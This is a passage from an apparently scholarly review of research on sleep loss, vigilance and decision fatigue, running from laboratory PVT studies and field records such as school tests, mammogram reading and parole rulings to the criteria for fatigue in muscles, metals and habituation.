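People usually stay awake during a rest break. Sleep is a longer rest with effects of its own, and researchers can control it closely. They set when volunteers go to bed and wake up, and test them every few hours while they are awake. They can then plot performance against hours awake or hours of sleep.

### The psychomotor vigilance test

Most of these researchers use the psychomotor vigilance test (PVT), a reaction-time test that usually takes ten minutes. A counter lights up and counts milliseconds, and the person presses a button as fast as possible to stop it. The display shows their time for about a second, and the next light comes after a random wait of 2 to 10 seconds. As Dorrian, Rogers and Dinges explain in *Psychomotor Vigilance Performance*, one test produces about 90 responses. Mackworth's clock produced about four signals in the same time.

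Researchers count a response of 500 milliseconds or more as a lapse. The light is bright and the person is waiting for it, so a late response can't come from difficulty telling a signal from a non-signal. Researchers also count false starts, when the person presses before the light appears. *Planning Ability and Alertness After Nap Deprivation* adds the average speed of the slowest 10% and the fastest 10% of responses. The slowest responses get slower when a person lapses more, and the fastest show whether the person has also slowed down at their best moments.

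Practice barely affects PVT scores because there is almost nothing to learn. Dorrian and colleagues write that people reach their usual level after one to three tests, compared with 30 to 60 for a test in which people match symbols to digits. *Sleep, Circadian Rhythms, and Psychomotor Vigilance* (Van Dongen and Dinges, 2005) shows that practice can hide the effects of sleep loss on other tests. People who spent eight hours a night in bed steadily improved at an adding and subtracting test over two weeks, while those who had four hours stayed at about the same level. Without the eight-hour group, an investigator would have concluded that short nights did no harm.

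Dinges helped to develop the PVT, so independent support for it is useful. An American army team led by Gregory Belenky ran a larger set of tests and chose to report the PVT because it was the most sensitive to short sleep and the least affected by learning. One weakness is that the counter shows people their own times, so they could notice that they are slowing and try harder, as Martin, Whittaker and Johnston (2022) mention in *Pupillometry and the vigilance decrement*.

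### Sleep pressure and the daily clock

PVT scores depend on the time of day and on how long the person has been awake. The usual explanation is the two-process model, which Borbély proposed in 1982. The first process is a pressure to sleep that rises while a person is awake and falls during sleep. The second is a daily rhythm, driven by a clock in the brain, that promotes wakefulness most in the early evening and least in the early morning.

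On an ordinary day the two processes work as follows:

1. In the morning, sleep pressure is low and the clock's push for wakefulness is weak.
2. Both rise during the day and roughly cancel out, so alertness stays fairly steady.
3. Late in the evening the clock's push fades while sleep pressure keeps growing, and the person falls asleep.
4. During the night sleep pressure drains, but the clock's push weakens further, so the person stays asleep.
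5. In the morning the clock's push rises above what is left of the sleep pressure, and the person wakes.

Van Dongen and Dinges estimate performance by subtracting sleep pressure from the body clock's push to stay awake. If someone stays up all night, sleep pressure keeps rising but the clock keeps its rhythm, so the person should do worst around dawn and then improve during the day, despite having been awake longer.

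Thirteen young men showed this pattern when they stayed awake for 88 hours and took the PVT every two hours. They had few lapses on the first day and more on each later day, but they always did better by day than at night. By the afternoon they had been awake longer and taken more tests than at dawn, so neither time awake nor work done can explain the improvement.

To isolate the daily rhythm, researchers use a constant routine. People stay awake for more than 24 hours in a fixed posture and dim light, while the researchers keep temperature, meals, activity and company constant. Any change in performance that repeats every 24 hours then probably comes from the body clock, while a steady worsening comes from time awake. The table lists the comparisons that separate the main causes of a decline.

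| Cause | Comparison | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Time awake | Tests at 8 p.m. on successive days without sleep | Time of day, length of test |
| Time of day | Tests around the clock in a constant routine | Posture, light, meals, activity |
| Time on task | First and last minutes of one test | Time of day and time awake, almost exactly |
| Earlier work | The opening minutes of a test, after longer or shorter earlier tests | Time of day, time awake, minutes into the test |

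These comparisons are imperfect because someone tested at 8 p.m. on the fourth day has also been in the laboratory three days longer than when tested on the first. A control group that lives there under the same conditions but sleeps normally shows how much the extra time affects performance.

### Short nights for a week or two

Few people stay awake for 88 hours, but many regularly sleep too little. Two experiments published in 2003 measured the effect of short nights on volunteers living in a laboratory: *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness* (Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues) and *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (Belenky, Wesensten and colleagues).

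| | Van Dongen and colleagues | Belenky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48 adults aged 21 to 38 | 66 licensed commercial drivers aged 24 to 62 |
| Hours in bed per night | 4, 6 or 8 | 3, 5, 7 or 9 |
| Number of nights | 14 | 7 |
| Comparison with no sleep | A fourth group, awake for 88 hours | None |
| PVT | Every 2 hours while awake | 4 times a day |
| Recovery | 3 days, with 8 hours in bed | 3 days, with 8 hours in bed |

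In the first experiment, people who had eight hours in bed showed no significant increase in lapses over the two weeks. Lapses rose almost in a straight line in the four-hour and six-hour groups, and faster in the four-hour group. By the end, both groups performed as badly as people who had gone one or two nights without any sleep.

In Belenky's experiment, the drivers with three hours in bed got worse throughout the week. Those with five hours slowed for a few days and then seemed to level off. The evidence that seven hours in bed did harm is weak. The seven-hour group never differed significantly from the nine-hour group, and its speed was clearly below its own starting level only during the recovery days. The nine-hour group stayed at its starting level for all ten days, so repeated testing and living in a laboratory did not by themselves slow people down.

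People sleep less than the time they spend in bed. Belenky's groups slept for an average of 2.9, 4.7, 6.3 and 7.9 hours a night. He and his colleagues inferred that people who sleep at least about four hours a night can keep their performance stable, although at a reduced level. Van Dongen's results count against this, because people who had six hours in bed a night kept getting worse for two weeks.

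*Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction* suggests that one week is too short to show whether performance has levelled off. In the first week, lapses increased at the same rate in people who had 5 hours in bed as in people who had 6.5 hours. In the second week, the rate rose to more than two and a half times its first-week level in the 5-hour group but hardly changed in the other group. Belenky's 5-hour group may therefore have levelled off only temporarily.

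Sleep loss harms more than reaction times. *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance Using Self-Reported Alertness* cites a meta-analysis of 19 studies in which short sleep impaired thinking, motor skills and mood.

### Why the simple model fails

The two-process model accounts well for the effects of a night or two without sleep, but it does not predict a steady decline over two weeks of short nights. In the model, the higher sleep pressure is, the faster it falls during sleep. After a few short nights, the pressure should be high enough that even four hours of sleep removes as much as the day adds, and performance should stop getting worse.

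A simplified version with invented figures shows the problem. Suppose each hour awake adds one unit of sleep pressure, and each hour of sleep removes a fifth of what remains. A person who normally sleeps eight hours a night sleeps four for 14 nights, then returns to eight.

| Morning | Sleep pressure on waking |
|---|---|
| Before the short nights | 3.2 |
| After 1 short night | 9.5 |
| After 2 short nights | 12.1 |
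| After 4 short nights | 13.6 |
| After 14 short nights | 13.9 |
| After 1 recovery night | 5.0 |
| After 2 recovery nights | 3.5 |

Nearly all the increase comes in the first four nights, and two recovery nights remove almost all of it. Van Dongen's volunteers, by contrast, got worse for 14 days and were still impaired after two recovery nights.

Researchers have proposed two explanations to replace this part of the model. Van Dongen and Dinges (2003) attribute the impairment to "cumulative excess wakefulness", the total time a person spends awake beyond what they can manage each day without harm. Van Dongen and colleagues put that limit at just under 16 hours. Someone who has four hours in bed is awake for at least 20 hours a day, which adds up to about 58 excess hours over two weeks. Belenky and colleagues propose instead that the brain adapts to short sleep by limiting how hard it works,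 and that this change takes days or weeks to reverse.

Both ideas could explain slow recovery. If excess wakefulness shrinks only when people are awake for less than 16 hours a day, ordinary eight-hour nights would barely reduce it. Belenky's idea is a better fit for a decline that levels off than for one that speeds up in the second week. But he and his colleagues did not measure the brain change they proposed, so their explanation rests on the shape of the performance curves.

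### Feeling normal while performing badly

In Van Dongen's experiment, ratings of sleepiness rose at first and then levelled off while lapses kept increasing. The ratings did not differ between the four-hour and six-hour groups, although PVT results did. In Belenky's experiment, only the three-hour group rated itself significantly sleepier during the week. The five-hour group became slower and lapsed more without reporting a clear change in sleepiness.

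The ratings also recovered before performance did. During the recovery days, Belenky's three-hour group felt as alert as at the start but was still slower and had more lapses. In *Differential Kinetics in Alteration and Recovery of Cognitive Processes*, young men's average sleepiness rating rose from 3.2 before a week of short nights to 4.7 after four nights, and was still 4.7 after seven. By the third recovery day it had dropped to 2.9, slightly below where it started.

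This is the reverse of what happened with Ackerman and Kanfer's students, who felt more fatigued but kept up their test scores. One possible reason is that people judge their sleepiness against the last few days, so a dull state comes to feel normal. The wartime pilots whose standards slipped without their noticing may have judged their instruments in a similar way. Whatever the reason, a person's own rating of their sleepiness cannot show that their performance has recovered.

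### How much sleep restores performance

People recover quickly from one long spell without sleep. After the 88 hours awake, seven of the men spent seven hours in bed on each of the next two nights, and their performance returned almost to its starting level. *The effects of one-night sleep deprivation and one-night recovery sleep* (2025) reports that people slowed on the PVT after a night without sleep, and that after one recovery night their speed did not differ significantly from the first day's. Their motivation also dropped and then returned after the recovery night.

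A very short recovery night may not be enough to restore performance. In *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation* (2026), people who slept for three hours after total deprivation still accumulated evidence slowly in a choice task. The speed of accumulation is the drift rate in the drift-diffusion model, which Chen, Stocco and Yamasaki applied to rest breaks.

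People recover more slowly from many short nights. After two weeks, the four-hour group in Van Dongen's experiment had nearly as many lapses as people typically had in the daytime during 88 hours awake. Two nights with eight hours in bed removed only part of the group's impairment. Belenky's three-hour group improved sharply after the first recovery night and then stopped improving. His five-hour group showed no significant recovery in three days.

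The best recovery curve comes from *Neurobehavioral Dynamics Following Chronic Sleep Restriction* (Banks, Van Dongen and colleagues, 2010). A control group of 17 adults spent ten hours in bed every night. Another 142 adults spent four hours in bed on each of five nights, then had a single recovery night of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 hours in bed. PVT performance improved with the length of the recovery night along an exponential curve, but even ten hours in bed did not restore it fully. Most studies of rest breaks do not compare several lengths of rest after the same earlier strain, as this one did.

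Two people can perform equally badly today and need different amounts of time to recover, because one missed three nights of sleep and the other slept too little for two weeks. Rest-break experiments could not show this, and a single score does not distinguish the two people. If recovery depended only on current performance and not on the previous days' sleep, people with equal scores should recover in the same time.

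The effect of earlier sleep can also outlast a longer period awake. In *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance*, 36 people spent seven nights with 6 hours in bed and, on a separate occasion, seven nights with 10 hours, each time followed by about 40 hours awake. When they were then allowed up to 12 hours in bed, they slept about 20 minutes longer after the week of short nights. They had slept nearly 20 hours less during that week than during the other, but the 12-hour limit left little room to make up the difference on the first night.

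Three things complicate the finding of slow recovery:

- **The starting level may have been low.** Belenky's drivers fell asleep in a little over six minutes on average in a daytime test before the short nights began, which is close to the range doctors consider abnormal. If they arrived short of sleep, they failed to return even to a reduced level.
- **A few people may drive the average.** Van Dongen and Dinges describe 19 people who twice stayed awake for 36 hours. Stable differences between individuals explained 67.5% of the variation in PVT performance, and each person's pattern was similar both times. A few very vulnerable people could therefore make a whole group seem slow to recover.
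- **People perform badly just after waking.** Researchers call this sleep inertia. In *Evaluate the effectiveness of cognitive stimulation and physiological dynamization on sleep inertia* (2026), people had on average two more lapses five minutes after waking from a recovery night than they had 55 minutes after. An investigator who tests people too early will underestimate what sleep has restored.

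Sleep inertia also limits the value of naps. Another 13 men in the 88-hour experiment could nap for up to two hours every 12 hours. Their lapses increased far less than those of the men who stayed awake, but they did badly immediately after each nap, especially at night. Naps of about ten minutes may help a little without causing sleep inertia.

### A steeper decline within one test

People perform worse as a ten-minute PVT goes on, even when rested, and sleep loss makes this decline much steeper. Martin and colleagues gave 25 people a version of the PVT without restricting their sleep, and performance got worse with time on task.

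Dorrian and colleagues show how the decline changed in one volunteer, who took the test at 8 p.m. on each of the four days of the 88-hour experiment. After 12 hours awake, his responses were fast and even from start to finish. After 36 hours, he had a few lapses, and some false starts near the end. After 60 hours, his lapses became frequent a few minutes into the test. After 84 hours, some responses took more than eight seconds.

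The physiologist Nathaniel Kleitman had noticed something similar with a colour-naming task. Sleep-deprived people could do nearly as well as usual for a short time if they made a fresh effort, but they slowed and made more errors as the task stretched from one minute to 12. A brief test can therefore miss the effect of sleep loss. A 20-minute PVT also produces far more than twice as many lapses as a 10-minute one.

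To explain these results, Dorrian and colleagues propose that the urge to sleep keeps intruding and the person keeps making an effort to resist it, so performance varies from moment to moment. False starts, which become more common with sleep loss, would then come from trying too hard. For some decades researchers thought that lapses alone explained the results, and that a sleepy person performed normally except during brief episodes of something like sleep. Lapses alone do not explain the false starts or the slowing of the fastest 10% of responses, which Belenky and colleagues confirmed for three and five hours in bed.

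Earlier work also affects performance during sleep loss. Dorrian and colleagues describe an experiment in which people stayed awake for 40 hours and took either a 10-minute or a 20-minute PVT every two hours. After about 22 hours awake, the 20-minute group was slower than the 10-minute group in the first ten minutes of the test at several times of day. Both groups had been awake equally long, so the extra testing seems to have slowed the 20-minute group, and the breaks between tests did not undo the effect.

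The result may be partly due to chance. People differ greatly in how much sleep loss impairs them, and performance when rested predicts only a small part of that difference. If the 20-minute group happened to include more vulnerable people, the two groups would have performed alike at first and then diverged, as they did. Giving both versions to the same people on separate occasions would remove this possibility.

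A break during a test can reverse some of the decline in performance, but *Modulating break types induces divergent low band EEG processes during post-break improvement* cites earlier findings that the improvement fades quickly. Sleep restores performance for longer, since the men who had been awake for 88 hours performed almost normally throughout the day after two nights in bed. These experiments did not compare a break with a night's sleep after the same work, so the difference in how long the benefits last is only approximate.

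### Fatigue or sleepiness

Writers disagree about what to call the effects of sleep loss. *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation* (2022) uses "fatigue" for the effects on performance. *Total sleep time, sleep efficiency, and next day subjective sleepiness* calls the drive towards sleep "sleepiness", and Hemmerich and colleagues likewise separate general wakefulness from the ability to keep watching for a target. Dorrian and colleagues recommend short tests because fatigue from the task could contaminate a measurement of sleep loss. May Smith, by contrast, cut sleep in 1916 to make sure that fatigue was present.

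There are good reasons to distinguish sleepiness from mental fatigue. By the working definition, mental work causes mental fatigue, but a person can become very sleepy without doing any. The men who stayed awake for 88 hours also improved every morning without resting, because of their body clocks. Some remedies for sleepiness involve no rest. In *Planning Ability and Alertness After Nap Deprivation*, people who had missed a nap responded faster after a short bout of aerobic exercise, while a nap taken sitting up made no difference.

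Mental work and sleep loss could still cause different states even though their effects are hard to separate in practice, which is one argument for using the same word for both. Sleep loss makes people less able to keep working, lowers their motivation and makes their performance decline faster with time on task. A night shift combines long work with long wakefulness and a bad time of day. An experimenter could test whether the states differ by giving people equal time awake and unequal amounts of mental work, then letting half of each group sleep while the other half rests awake for the same time. If the extra impairment from the work cleared equally well in both halves, while the impairment from being awake cleared only in those who slept, the two would be different states.

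## Records from schools, clinics and courts

Schools, clinics and courts keep records of work with real consequences, much of it done by people with years of experience, whereas volunteers in a laboratory lose little if they do badly. The records are also far larger than laboratory data sets, and a million decisions can reveal a change too small for any laboratory experiment to detect.

The weakness of these records is that the work usually wasn't assigned at random. Suppose a doctor prescribes more antibiotics at 5 p.m. than at 9 a.m. She may be tired, but patients who come after work may also have different illnesses from those who come in the morning. Unlike the signals in Mackworth's clock test, cases in a clinic can change through the day, so the investigator has to show that late cases resemble early ones or find a setting where cases arrive in random order.

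### Test scores through the school day

Pupils in Danish public schools take national tests on computers, at an hour that depends mainly on the class timetable and on when a computer room is free. Sievertsen, Gino and Piovesan (2016), in *Cognitive fatigue influences students' performance on standardized tests*, analysed about two million tests that 570,376 pupils took over four school years. Scores fell by 0.9% of a standard deviation for every hour later in the day (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 1.0%) and were 1.7% of a standard deviation higher after a break (1.2% to 2.2%). The pattern held when the researchers compared tests that the same pupil took at different hours.

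These effects are small. A loss of 0.9% of a standard deviation would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 49.6th. Weak pupils lost more, 1.3% an hour at the 10th percentile, and gained 2.7% from a break. The strongest pupils lost 0.4% an hour and gained nothing from breaks.

The table gives average scores by starting time, before any adjustment for differences between schools, subjects and pupils.

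| Start of test | Difference from 8 a.m. (% of a standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| 9 a.m. | −5.0 |
| 10 a.m. | −3.8 |
| 11 a.m. | −6.0 |
| 12 noon | −3.3 |
| 1 p.m. | −3.9 |

Scores recover at 10 a.m. and noon, shortly after breaks end at most schools. The body clock is unlikely to produce two dips and two recoveries in five hours, so the breaks are the more likely cause. But children eat, play and chat during breaks, and the records are not enough to separate the effect of rest from the effects of those activities.

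The researchers also did not know when each pupil had last had a break. They telephoned a tenth of the schools, heard back from 95, and counted every test that began at 8, 10 or 12 as following a break. A test at 8 a.m. comes before any lessons, so part of the 1.7% may reflect pupils being fresh at the start of the day.

Francesca Gino, one of the three researchers, has since faced allegations, which she denies, of falsifying data in other studies. Her co-author Hans Sievertsen states on Many Co-Authors, a website where her collaborators report who handled their data, that she never had access to this study's raw data and took no part in the analysis.

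### Practice at thinking for longer

The Danish records compare tests at different hours. Other researchers have looked for a decline within a single test. In *Cognitive Endurance as Human Capital*, Brown, Kaur and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce this decline among 1,636 pupils in six private primary schools for low-income families around Lucknow, India. They define cognitive endurance as the ability to sustain performance over time in a mentally demanding activity.

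The researchers randomly assigned each pupil to one of three groups. One group practised maths problems on a tablet in sessions of about 20 minutes, one to three times a week for up to six months. A second played puzzles with no words or numbers, such as mazes. The control group had the usual study period, in which a teacher wrote a few problems on the board and left the children to work on them. The practice groups did 10 to 20 more hours of concentrated work than the control group.

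All three groups then took 12- to 30-minute tests of listening, abstract reasoning and maths. Each pupil got the questions in a random order, so late questions were no harder than early ones, and pupils had ample time to finish. In the control group, the chance of a correct answer fell by 12% from the start of a test to the end. Practice reduced the decline in the second half by about 22%, and practising with puzzles worked as well as practising with maths.

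Pupils got about half of the earliest questions right, so a 12% decline is a loss of about six percentage points. Practice reduced this loss by a little more than one percentage point. The benefit was still present three to five months after the sessions ended, and school grades rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, including in Hindi and English, which neither group had practised.

Practice made almost no difference to the first fifth of a test. If it had made the children more confident or more eager to do well, they should have done better from the start. Brown and colleagues also offered toys for high scores in some of the tests. The toys raised scores at the beginning but did not reduce the decline, and in a 2025 presentation the researchers reported that the children offered toys declined faster.

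This differs from Hopstaken's experiment, in which a larger reward late in the session restored performance. The toys were on offer throughout, so the children may have made their extra effort early. The tests had no rest breaks, so the trial cannot show whether fatigue or boredom caused the decline. It does show that how steeply a person's performance declines depends partly on what they are used to. Two pupils with the same knowledge can decline at different rates, so a long test will rank them differently from a short one.

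### Breast screening

In England, two specialists independently read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) in batches and decide whether to recall her for more tests. If specialists get worse at detecting cancer during a batch and both read it in the same order, they are most likely to miss cancers in the same women. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested whether reading in opposite orders would find more cancers.

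In a trial of 1,194,147 women at 46 screening centres, a computer randomly assigned each batch to be read by two specialists in either the same order or opposite orders. The specialists found cancer in 0.88% of women when they read in opposite orders and 0.87% when they read in the same order, a difference of 0.01 percentage points (confidence interval −0.02 to 0.04).

The reason seems to be that there was little decline to correct. In an unplanned analysis, a single reader was about as likely to detect a cancer in the 40th case as in the first (odds ratio 0.987, confidence interval 0.929 to 1.048). The readers did recall fewer women as the batch went on, from 6.4% at the first case to 4.6% at the 40th.

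Reading forty cases takes only 20 to 30 minutes. *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) used the same records to follow 360 specialists through up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most of them over two hours. The records included cancers that appeared within three years of screening, so the researchers could also count cancers the specialists had missed.

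| | Start | 100th case | 200th case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled for more tests | 4.66% | 3.69% | 3.24% |
| Average time per case | 73.7 seconds | 60.6 seconds | 55.1 seconds |

The specialists worked faster and raised fewer false alarms, with no significant change in the share of cancers they caught. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the first and last recall rates amounts to 28,400 women a year.

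The lack of a significant change does not rule out a small decline. The researchers estimated that every five additional cases multiplied the odds of detecting a cancer by 0.998, with a confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 cases, this compounds to a fall in the odds of about 8%, with an interval from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 3%.

Norwegian records are closer to that estimate than the two teams' conclusions suggest. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues analysed 2,937,312 readings in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (2021). According to Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, the Norwegian readers detected about 5% fewer cancers after 100 cases than in the first ten. The English estimate, compounded over 100 cases, is a fall of about 4%. False alarms in Norway fell by 19% over the same cases. If the decline in detection is real, it is small, and much smaller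 than the drop in any of the watchkeeping groups that Jerison and Pickett plotted.

In signal detection terms, the readers became more reluctant to recall women but not clearly less sensitive. Their recall rate fell from about 5% at the start of a working day to 3.5% by the 200th case, and rose to 4.7% at the start of a session that followed a break of 20 minutes or more.

This is close to the comparison needed to separate fatigue from learning how rare signals are. English readers must examine at least 5,000 cases a year, so they already know that cancers are rare, and a 20-minute break cannot make them forget it. Something other than learning must therefore shift their criterion during a session. It need not be fatigue, because the readers' overall accuracy improved as they went on. They may need time to settle into the work. A "break" in these records also means only that a reader entered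 no decisions for 20 minutes, and some readers may have spent that time seeing patients.

### Decision fatigue in clinics

Decision fatigue is the idea that making many decisions tires people, so that they then make worse ones or choose whatever takes the least effort. Much of the evidence comes from medical records. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites a study by Linder and colleagues, who found that family doctors became more likely to prescribe antibiotics as a shift went on. Philpot and colleagues found more opioid prescriptions for low-back pain towards the end of the day. The usual explanation is that a prescription satisfies the patient and ends the appointment quickly.

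*An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* describes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts, in which financial analysts became less accurate as they issued more forecasts in a day. But analysts choose the order of their forecasts and may leave the difficult companies until last, which could also explain the decline.

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, argue that studies of decision fatigue in field data leave researchers too much freedom. The theory rarely specifies in advance which decision a tired person should make. Researchers have used fatigue to explain increased prescribing, reluctance to recommend surgery, and nurses' tendency to rate cases as more urgent. Both prescribing and declining to operate have been treated as the easy option, although one adds treatment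 and the other withholds it. If almost any trend through the day can count as evidence of fatigue, some studies will find one by chance.

A researcher can reduce this freedom by stating the prediction first. For example, *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Australian family doctors become more likely to prescribe antibiotics, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) and opioids, which the researchers had classed in advance as less effortful to prescribe.

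Andersson and colleagues went further. They submitted their hypotheses and analysis plan to a journal, which accepted the study before they had the results. They used records from a Swedish telephone service where nurses rate how urgently callers need care, on a scale of five levels. Their reasoning ran as follows:

1. Asking questions and weighing the answers takes effort, and that effort feels more costly to a tired nurse.
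2. She will therefore gather less information and rely more on what she already expects of callers.
3. Her ratings should then fall more often on the level she uses most.
4. When she cannot easily rule out something serious, she should choose a higher level to be safe, so average ratings should also rise.

The researchers compared nurses during the overlap of the morning and afternoon shifts, when nurses who have worked for hours and nurses who have just arrived take calls from the same queue, and callers reach one or the other by chance. They did not compare different hours of the day because the kinds of patients who call change with the hour. They also compared nurses' ratings before and after breaks in busy periods.

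Neither prediction held. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if tiredness made no difference as if it had the predicted effect. An earlier study had found that telephone nurses gave more urgent ratings the more work they had done since their last break. The Swedish result deserves more weight because most research like the earlier study analyzed existing records without a plan fixed in advance.

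The nurses could still have been tired. Nobody asked how they felt, and a tired nurse may take care to rate her callers as she did in the morning. Andersson and colleagues also accept that there may be weaker effects, or effects in particular kinds of work.

### The parole rulings

The best-known study of decision fatigue concerns Israeli judges. Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso (2011) analysed 1,112 rulings, mostly on parole requests, that eight judges made on 50 days over ten months. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and nearly none by the end, and the share returned to about 65% after a break. The researchers suggested that judges who have made many decisions fall back on the easiest one, which is to refuse the request.

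If the whole effect were real, a prisoner's place in the queue would matter more than almost anything in his file, which is itself a reason to look for other causes.

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected in the same year that the order of cases was not random. The parole board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before it took a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last within each group. These prisoners are less likely to get parole regardless of who hears their cases or when. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern persisted after they accounted for legal representation. This addresses the point about lawyers, but other weaknesses in the late cases that were missing from the records could still have contributed.

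Andreas Glöckner (2016) raised a different problem, the timing of sessions. Rulings in a prisoner's favour took about seven minutes and refusals about five. A judge who can tell from the file that a case will be long may prefer to take the break first. Cases late in a session will then be mostly short, and short cases are mostly refusals.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose half of all requests should be granted and the judge always rules correctly. Granting a request takes ten minutes, refusing one takes five, and a session lasts at most 30 minutes. The judge takes a break when the next case would not fit in the time left.

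| Place in the session | Sessions that get this far | Requests granted |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 3rd | 100% | 50% |
| 4th | 69% | 36% |
| 5th | 19% | 17% |
| 6th | 2% | 0% |

In the example, the rate of grants falls from 50% to zero and returns to 50% after the break, although the judge never tires or makes a mistake. A sixth case fits only if all six are refusals, because a single grant would take too much time.

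This mechanism cannot explain everything Danziger and colleagues reported. It does not affect the first cases of a session, when any case still fits, but the actual rate of grants began to fall early. Glöckner concluded that the researchers had overestimated the effect, and Andersson and colleagues describe overestimation as the main theme of the debate. They also cite an unpublished replication that found a weaker effect, and later court studies with conflicting results.

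Even a real decline in favorable rulings would be hard to interpret. The judges ate during the breaks, so hunger could explain the pattern as well as fatigue could. A biopsy can show whether a mammogram was read correctly, but parole rulings have no such check. The records therefore show that judges refused parole more often late in a session, but not that they judged worse.

### Why experts often hold up

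Laboratory watchkeepers' performance reliably declines within half an hour, while English mammogram readers maintained or nearly maintained their detection for two hours. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues point to differences in the work. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has decided, so a brief lapse delays the decision by only a few seconds, as it did in Bills's self-paced tasks. The readers also choose when to stop, and they have good reason to care about the result.

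Control over the pace of work may matter most. In a study of 22 airport baggage screeners who controlled the timing of the images, performance showed little sign of decline when the workload was low or moderate, but it declined when the workload was high. High stakes alone do not prevent a decline, since wartime radar operators, who could not control when a blip appeared, missed more as their watch went on. The results with toys in the Indian schools also suggest this, though a toy is a modest incentive.

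Control over breaks also affects what the records can show. A specialist who feels her attention slipping can stop at the 60th case, so the records contain no later cases from that session. The results did not change when the researchers analysed sessions of the same length separately to check whether the pattern came from comparing different readers. But every long session in the data is still one that a reader felt able to continue. Steady performance in these sessions is good evidence that experts working at their own pace can continue for two hours without much harm, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would perform if somebody else decided when they could stop.

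## Which signatures a machine would have to show

Physiologists already apply the word "fatigue" to muscles, and engineers apply it to metals. Biologists who study habituation have had to decide which declines in an animal's responses should not count as fatigue. Their decisions are a guide to the features a decline in a machine's performance would need to count as fatigue.

### Muscles, metals and slime moulds

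Physiologists call a muscle fatigued when use has reduced its ability to produce force or shorten quickly, and rest restores that ability. A weak muscle also produces little force, so the investigator has to measure the force several times and see it fall. An injured muscle loses force too, but a short rest does not restore it, so a strict test includes a rest and another measurement afterward.

The definition leaves out how the person feels. *Biomarkers of peripheral muscle fatigue during exercise* separates muscle fatigue from the sensation of tiredness. It also points out that fatigue from a marathon differs from the fatigue that prevents a tenth bench press, and that the rate of recovery varies with the cause. Physiologists call both "fatigue" because both fit the same pattern of loss and recovery.

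A muscle can work for hours without fatigue if the load is light enough. For the diaphragm, the main breathing muscle, researchers measure the load by multiplying two fractions: the pressure of each breath as a share of the person's maximum, and the share of the time spent breathing in. Most healthy people can continue for more than two hours if the product is about 0.18 or less. Someone who uses 40% of their maximum pressure and breathes in for 40% of the time has a product of 0.16 and can carry on. At 60% of maximum pressure with the same timing, the product is 0.24 and the muscle eventually fails. Likewise, a machine whose performance holds steady on an easy test may have had too light a load to show fatigue.

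Physiologists can also check whether a person is really trying by electrically stimulating the nerve during a maximum effort. If the stimulation adds force, the person was not using the whole muscle. When Bellemare and Bigland-Ritchie did this with the diaphragm, stimulation added no force at first. As the volunteers went on breathing against a resistance, they activated the muscle less and less fully. This is the kind of independent check that Muscio wanted for mental work.

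Engineers use the word "fatigue" more loosely. In 1829 Wilhelm Albert, a German mining official, investigated why the hoist chains in iron mines broke. He built a machine that loaded a chain repeatedly, and found that failure depended on the size of the load and the number of repetitions, not on an accidental overload. Small cracks form in the metal and grow with each repetition until the part breaks. Metal fatigue, like muscle fatigue, is caused by use, but the cracks do not close when the loading stops, so the metal does not recover.

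Habituation is the most useful precedent because biologists identify it by an agreed list of features. Thompson and Spencer drew up the list in 1966, with nine features according to *Impaired hypoglycaemia awareness in type 1 diabetes*. Specialists met in August 2007 to revise it. The resulting paper, *Habituation revisited* (Rankin, Abrams and colleagues, 2009), made substantial changes to only a few features and added one, about long-term habituation. Among other features, the response weakens as the stimulus repeats and returns at least partly when the stimulus stops. A strong new stimulus also brings it back.

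The list lets biologists use the word "habituation" for organisms very unlike people. *Habituation as optimal filtering* describes habituation in *Stentor*, a single-celled organism that contracts when disturbed, and in *Mimosa*, a plant that closes its leaflets. Neither has a brain, but both stop responding after repeated harmless disturbances.

Researchers have not always distinguished habituation from fatigue. *Habituation to pain* reports that some fields once called habituation "fatigue", and *The vigilance decrement* reports that some early theories of the decrement drew on habituation. Rankin and colleagues now define habituation as a decline that "does not involve sensory adaptation/sensory fatigue or motor fatigue". An investigator therefore needs a test that separates the two.

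Recovery alone does not show whether a decline is habituation or fatigue. Bonzanni, Rouleau and colleagues (2020), in *Optogenetically induced cellular habituation in non-neuronal cells*, gave human kidney cells a light-sensitive channel and flashed light at them for 20 seconds. The cells' electrical response shrank as the flashes repeated and returned to full size after about 27 seconds without light. The researchers write that this reversibility distinguishes habituation from fatigue, but muscle fatigue is also reversible by definition.

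A change of stimulus works better. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with no nervous system. Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016), in *Habituation in non-neural organisms*, had 410 slime moulds crawl across a small bridge of jelly once a day to reach food. The bridges were plain for 200 of them and contained quinine for 140 and caffeine for 70, both of which slime moulds avoid. On the first day they crossed a plain bridge in about an hour and a quinine bridge in four. By the end of five days the quinine group was crossing twice as fast.

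On the sixth day, slime moulds given their usual repellent avoided it much less than slime moulds new to it did. Those given the other repellent avoided it as strongly as if they had never met a repellent. This ruled out fatigue, which would have weakened avoidance of both. After two days of bridges without repellent, the quinine group had fully regained its avoidance of quinine, and the caffeine group had partly regained its avoidance of caffeine.

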